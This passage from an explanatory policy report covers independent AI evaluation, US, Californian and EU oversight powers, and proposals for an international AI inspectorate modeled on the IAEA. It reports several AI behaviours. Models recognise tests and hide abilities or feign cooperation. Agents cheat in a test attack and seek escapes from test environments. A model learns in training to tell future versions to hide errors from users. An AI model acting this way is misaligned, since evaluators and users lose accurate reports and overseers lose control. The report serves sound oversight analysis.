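Most of these evaluators are therefore independent of the companies in a narrow sense, but more diverse funders and members would make their impartiality easier to trust. In its own letter, the Forum similarly asks developers to admit several organisations with differing views. Having several evaluators adds less than it seems to if they all depend on the same donors and hire from the same circles.

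### What testing cannot establish

Even a fully independent evaluator relies on tests, and a clean result does not prove that a model is safe. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks. A popular model might perform 3,000 tasks in a minute, but an evaluator who ran that many tests would still have about a 5% chance of seeing nothing wrong, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05.

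The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can often recognise tests, and that some respond by hiding abilities or appearing more cooperative than they are. If the model in the example recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tests to have the same confidence, and if it recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

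A model can misbehave even when it recognises that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and cheated to pass it. Tests therefore still reveal a good deal of bad behaviour, but evaluators can't assume it is a representative sample.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to look beyond a model's answers and examine its internal workings. It also recommends that outsiders review how a company trained a model, because the finished version may not show tendencies that were visible earlier. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) reports that OpenAI found its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Testing only the final model might not reveal where such a habit came from. Apollo planned to offer training reviews, so it had an interest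 in recommending them, but the technical argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

Even with these methods, test results alone are not enough to judge how likely a permanent loss of control is. That judgment requires a further argument, which carries the risks of error that physicists faced at Brookhaven.

### A small field

Few people assess AI developers from the outside. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, calls the field "relatively nascent" and says outside assessment can complement companies' internal checks but not replace them, partly because internal teams know their own systems best. Internal teams do have that advantage, but the argument also suits companies that would prefer to keep the decisions for themselves.

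The shortage of experts limits both the amount and the quality of the work. Three investigators handled the largest known AI incident of the year, and they had to rely on AI models that accepted claims too readily to read the evidence. Developers most want to hire the people who are best able to do this work. A strict waiting period between working for a developer and working as an outside investigator would improve independence, but it would shrink an already small pool of experts.

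When there are few outside evaluators, they also have fewer chances to catch each other's mistakes. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a flaw in its methods could mislead all five companies. And because METR needs each company's permission, a single dispute could end its access to one of the world's most advanced developers.

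## What can governments require, and could states share an overseer?

Outside evaluators can work inside an AI company only while the company lets them. A government can act without the company's consent, but only if a law gives it the power, and as of December 2026 those laws differ widely. The most forceful American intervention so far, which cut off users' access to two Anthropic models in June, relied on export rules.

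### Voluntary early access in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It lets a developer ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models count, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

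The framework covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was a mediocre hacker would not qualify. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the order resembles a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

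### The withdrawal of two models

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it sent Anthropic a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

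According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. An unnamed White House official called the controls a last resort, after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government never published a specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether it prevented an attack or overreacted.

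The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. In return, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order took effect within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights private. If the company had published the weights, the government could have punished it but could not have recalled the models.

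### Does this amount to licensing?

Companies can legally ignore the June framework, so the order creates no licensing requirement. But the export controls did create one, and Anthropic needed a licence to export the two models until Lutnick stated in his letter that it no longer did.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused after what happened to its rival. The centre is a think tank critical of Trump, but it says experts across the political spectrum share its view. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, made the same case in Lawfare, so the two articles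 should not count as separate opinions.

The framework may pressure companies even without threats. The newsletter hightechir, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the government helps choose the trusted partners who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The newsletter also raises the possibility that companies will ignore the framework if nothing forces them to use it.

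The United States therefore has some of the power of a licensing agency without the procedures that let people challenge its decisions. The Food and Drug Administration publishes the standard a drug has to meet, and a company can appeal a refusal. The AI framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this arrangement the worst version of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts only after release, but reports that Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments.

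Secrecy about test methods is easier to defend than secrecy about thresholds. De Mooy (2026), in the Atlantic Council article *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, observes that the government has long published the encryption bit lengths that need export approval, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether a rule applied to them, and attackers learned little. De Mooy would also require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before the government suspends a widely used model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

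Such rules give a company a reason to disclose less if its own disclosures can trigger a shutdown, so the Atlantic Council's article recommends that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

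California's SB 53 does not require independent audits. An earlier version would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly audits from 2026. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, and a company that used none can comply by saying so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than one hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

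Federal law is weaker still. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, said in the spring that no federal law governed how companies build, test or release the most powerful systems. She proposes that the government accredit private organisations that would work inside the laboratories and call in federal and state enforcers when a company falls short. Embedded evaluators would then have somebody with legal power who has to listen to them, which they now lack.

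Several bills address parts of the problem. The Center for American Progress calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address it. The center wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. A draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them under the new Democratic majorities.

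A federal law might also displace California's. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Some supporters of regulation also want a single national rule, because companies build these models for the whole country, but they risk losing the modest duties California imposes before Congress replaces them.

### The European Union's AI Act

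The European Union has the broadest written powers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code, which helps companies show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators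 in most cases where a model might be more dangerous than those already on sale.

| Rule | What a developer must do | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, since early access is voluntary | Not under the order |
| American export controls | Get a licence before foreign nationals use a controlled model | In effect yes, as in June 2026 |
| California's law | Publish a framework, follow it and report critical incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
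| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Yes, within the European market |

Legal powers can be hard to use. On 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to an earlier Mythos model, PPC Land reports. Nobody yet knows how the Commission would respond if a large American company refused access.

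### Can a government that buys AI judge it impartially?

The AI companies neither appoint nor pay the officials who oversee them, so these officials are independent of the companies in the usual sense. Their impartiality is much more doubtful. The order on early access lists "our global AI dominance" among its aims. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that when Lutnick announced the return of Fable 5, he said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" it and to strengthen American leadership in AI. The Atomic Energy Commission also both promoted and regulated an industry until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

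The government also buys AI models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. When a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the NSA has a danger to measure but also a tool it might want, because it breaks into foreign computer systems. A buyer has good reason to test what it buys, and the memorandum calls for reliable and controllable systems. But the government has less reason to test for harms to people in other countries.

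A government can also come into conflict with a company it buys from. In March, after Anthropic had tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic and the government were still in court over this when the Commerce Department, which had a testing agreement with the company, ordered the June shutdown. Transformer's article suggests that the order was retaliation. The Center for American Progress thinks the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it fears that officials could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a new model.

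Economists' theories of regulatory failure mostly concern officials who are too close to an industry or too afraid of blame. Here the danger is that officials use safety powers for other ends, which could make them too lenient with one developer and too harsh with another. Sam Altman, whose company benefits from government contracts, has also objected to the government picking customers.

Moving the evaluations would help a little. The Atlantic Council's article proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, lead them, and that export officials act only on its written findings. The centre is more transparent than the NSA, but it still answers to a commerce secretary who promotes American AI. A body with protected commissioners would be more independent of that promotion, though such protection can be weak, as when Trump dismissed a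 nuclear regulator in 2025.

The European Commission buys less frontier AI, and few of the leading developers are European, so it has less reason to be lenient with them. However, it also promotes European technology, and one of its offices both supports AI innovation and enforces the Act. An American company might reasonably ask whether a strict decision reflected the risk of its model or a wish to help a European competitor.

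### September 2026 at the United Nations

An international body might be independent of any one government's interests, but it would be subject to disputes among governments. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", because future agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel described practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but made no recommendations.

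On the same day, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). News reports described it as a declaration by 22 countries, but its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the EU, because two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission.

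The declaration's signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the declaration is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch.

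The next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The day after that, Altman and Dario Amodei told the Security Council that they supported common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Two of the largest American developers were thus asking for more international cooperation than their government would accept, although these statements committed the companies to little, as did the White House accord they had both signed.

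Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could end reckless conduct quickly by enforcing their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threatening executives with prison.

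Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Stubb also prefers that model but wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it would sit under the UN. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the proposal, since they are smaller and more focused.

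### How nuclear inspectors work, and what they missed in Iraq

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has. Inspectors check the records, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras, and then compare the figures:

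missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Even for a material this easy to measure, the accounts never balance exactly. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the accounts give them a 95% chance of detecting a theft only when the loss is at least about 3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs. Inspectors therefore need seals and cameras as much as they need accounts.

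Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, and at secret plants elsewhere. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in the country. Within months they found equipment for enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method used in the Manhattan Project. They also learned that Iraq, after invading Kuwait, had begun a hurried plan to turn the inspected fuel into a bomb.

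The earlier reports had accurately described everything the inspectors saw. An outside AI evaluator who is allowed to examine only agreed models, dates and questions can be misled in the same way, because an accurate report on the declared part gives no information about the rest.

The IAEA's member governments then widened its powers in stages. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared places. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states declare far more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. Such samples exposed undeclared enrichment work in Iran in 2003. But each state chooses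 whether to accept the protocol, and states hiding nuclear work have the strongest reason to refuse it.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The IAEA's basic method is counting, and inspectors could also count the specialised chips used to develop advanced AI. Developers need thousands of them, in large data centres that use a lot of electricity and that an inspector could find and visit. But a chip that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions, so an inspector would have to check how it was used. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, whereas physics fixes the amount of uranium a simple bomb needs. Once training ends, a thief can carry the model's weights on a few disks. Inspection could therefore give warning of a large training run, but it would be a poor way to trace a finished model.

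An overseer would have few sites to inspect. In its first report, the UN panel found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Companies from these two countries also develop almost all leading general-purpose models. If both countries accepted inspectors, a small staff could cover most frontier AI development.

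Countries' consent to inspection is much harder to obtain for AI than it was for nuclear power. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted full inspection in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, had no such duty and opened only the civilian sites they chose. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with these two states, and the countries that most want one have little frontier AI to inspect.

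Rival powers have sometimes let each other's inspectors in. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each checked that the other had destroyed its medium-range missiles. The case shows that two governments that distrust each other can accept inspection when each wants to limit the other, though missiles are easier to count than software projects.

### The October letter and its critics

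On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a narrower body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The signatories want developers to keep such models off outside networks at first. They also want companies to improve both a model's behaviour and the barriers around it, since nobody can yet rely on a model to act as its developers intended, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026).

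Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of a threat to human existence. The signatories partly agree, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger barriers could have prevented, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. The UN panel drew the same immediate lesson but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

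If LeCun is right, better engineering will end such incidents, but if the panel is right, agents will keep looking for ways out of well-built test environments and some will succeed. A register of attempted escapes would help to decide between these views by showing whether the number falls as the barriers improve. LeCun's view is therefore a better argument against an international pause than against reporting. Aircraft crashes are also mostly engineering and human failures, and airlines became safer partly because investigators published what went wrong.

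Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters four days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act has an advantage over a shared overseer because it already exists. It is binding, includes incident reporting, and applies to any company that wants European customers, so it needs no treaty with Washington.

However, the Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a developer's own tests. If a company later sells a model in Europe, the duty to assess systemic risk can cover the model's development. But a company that kept its strongest model for internal use might avoid most of the Act. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of Virkkunen's Commission, had signed the September declaration asking states to explore a new institution,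 so European leaders do not seem to agree that existing law is enough.

### Advice, registers and inspection

States find it easy to create an advisory body because they give up almost nothing. The UN panel can publish what it likes about AI, but it cannot demand a document or enter a laboratory, and its mandate excludes military AI. Any government can ignore it. Its independence still matters because it can influence governments only through its reputation. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that states appointed the 40 members and that the panel named its donors but did not publish the amounts and conditions of their donations or its members' own interests. They also found that the panel relied on developers' evidence while warning against letting developers assess themselves. In September the panel's secretariat stated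 that the UN does not review or approve its findings, which answers only one of these concerns.

A register would require more of states. Each state would have to make its companies report failures and then share the reports abroad, including details that might embarrass the state or help an attacker. But it would keep its own laws and investigators. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the October letter, said that shared reporting need not mean one regulatory system for every country.

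The benefit of a shared register depends on how many incidents each country would see on its own. Suppose a new kind of escape happens independently about six times a year, spread evenly over ten countries. Each country would have only a 12% chance of seeing two or more cases in a year, while a shared register would have a 98% chance of recording that many. But if 60% of the cases happened in the United States, American officials would have an 87% chance of seeing at least two on their own. Other countries would then need American reports most, but the United States would gain least from the register unless it also wanted to know about failures in China.

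Inspection is the most intrusive requirement, because foreign officials would enter private companies, where they might learn trade or military secrets or conclude that the host government had broken its commitments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further by halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. States would then give up a choice about their own development as well as some privacy.

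Enforcement is also a problem. When the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can report that state to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto sanctions over their own AI. Smaller groups of states may therefore set up a shared overseer first. Arab48 reported that in September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with other G7 ministers about a technology stability board that would evaluate models.

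Even cooperation between close allies depends on the government of the country where the developers are based. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing until 11 October, although the institute had the expertise to test them throughout.
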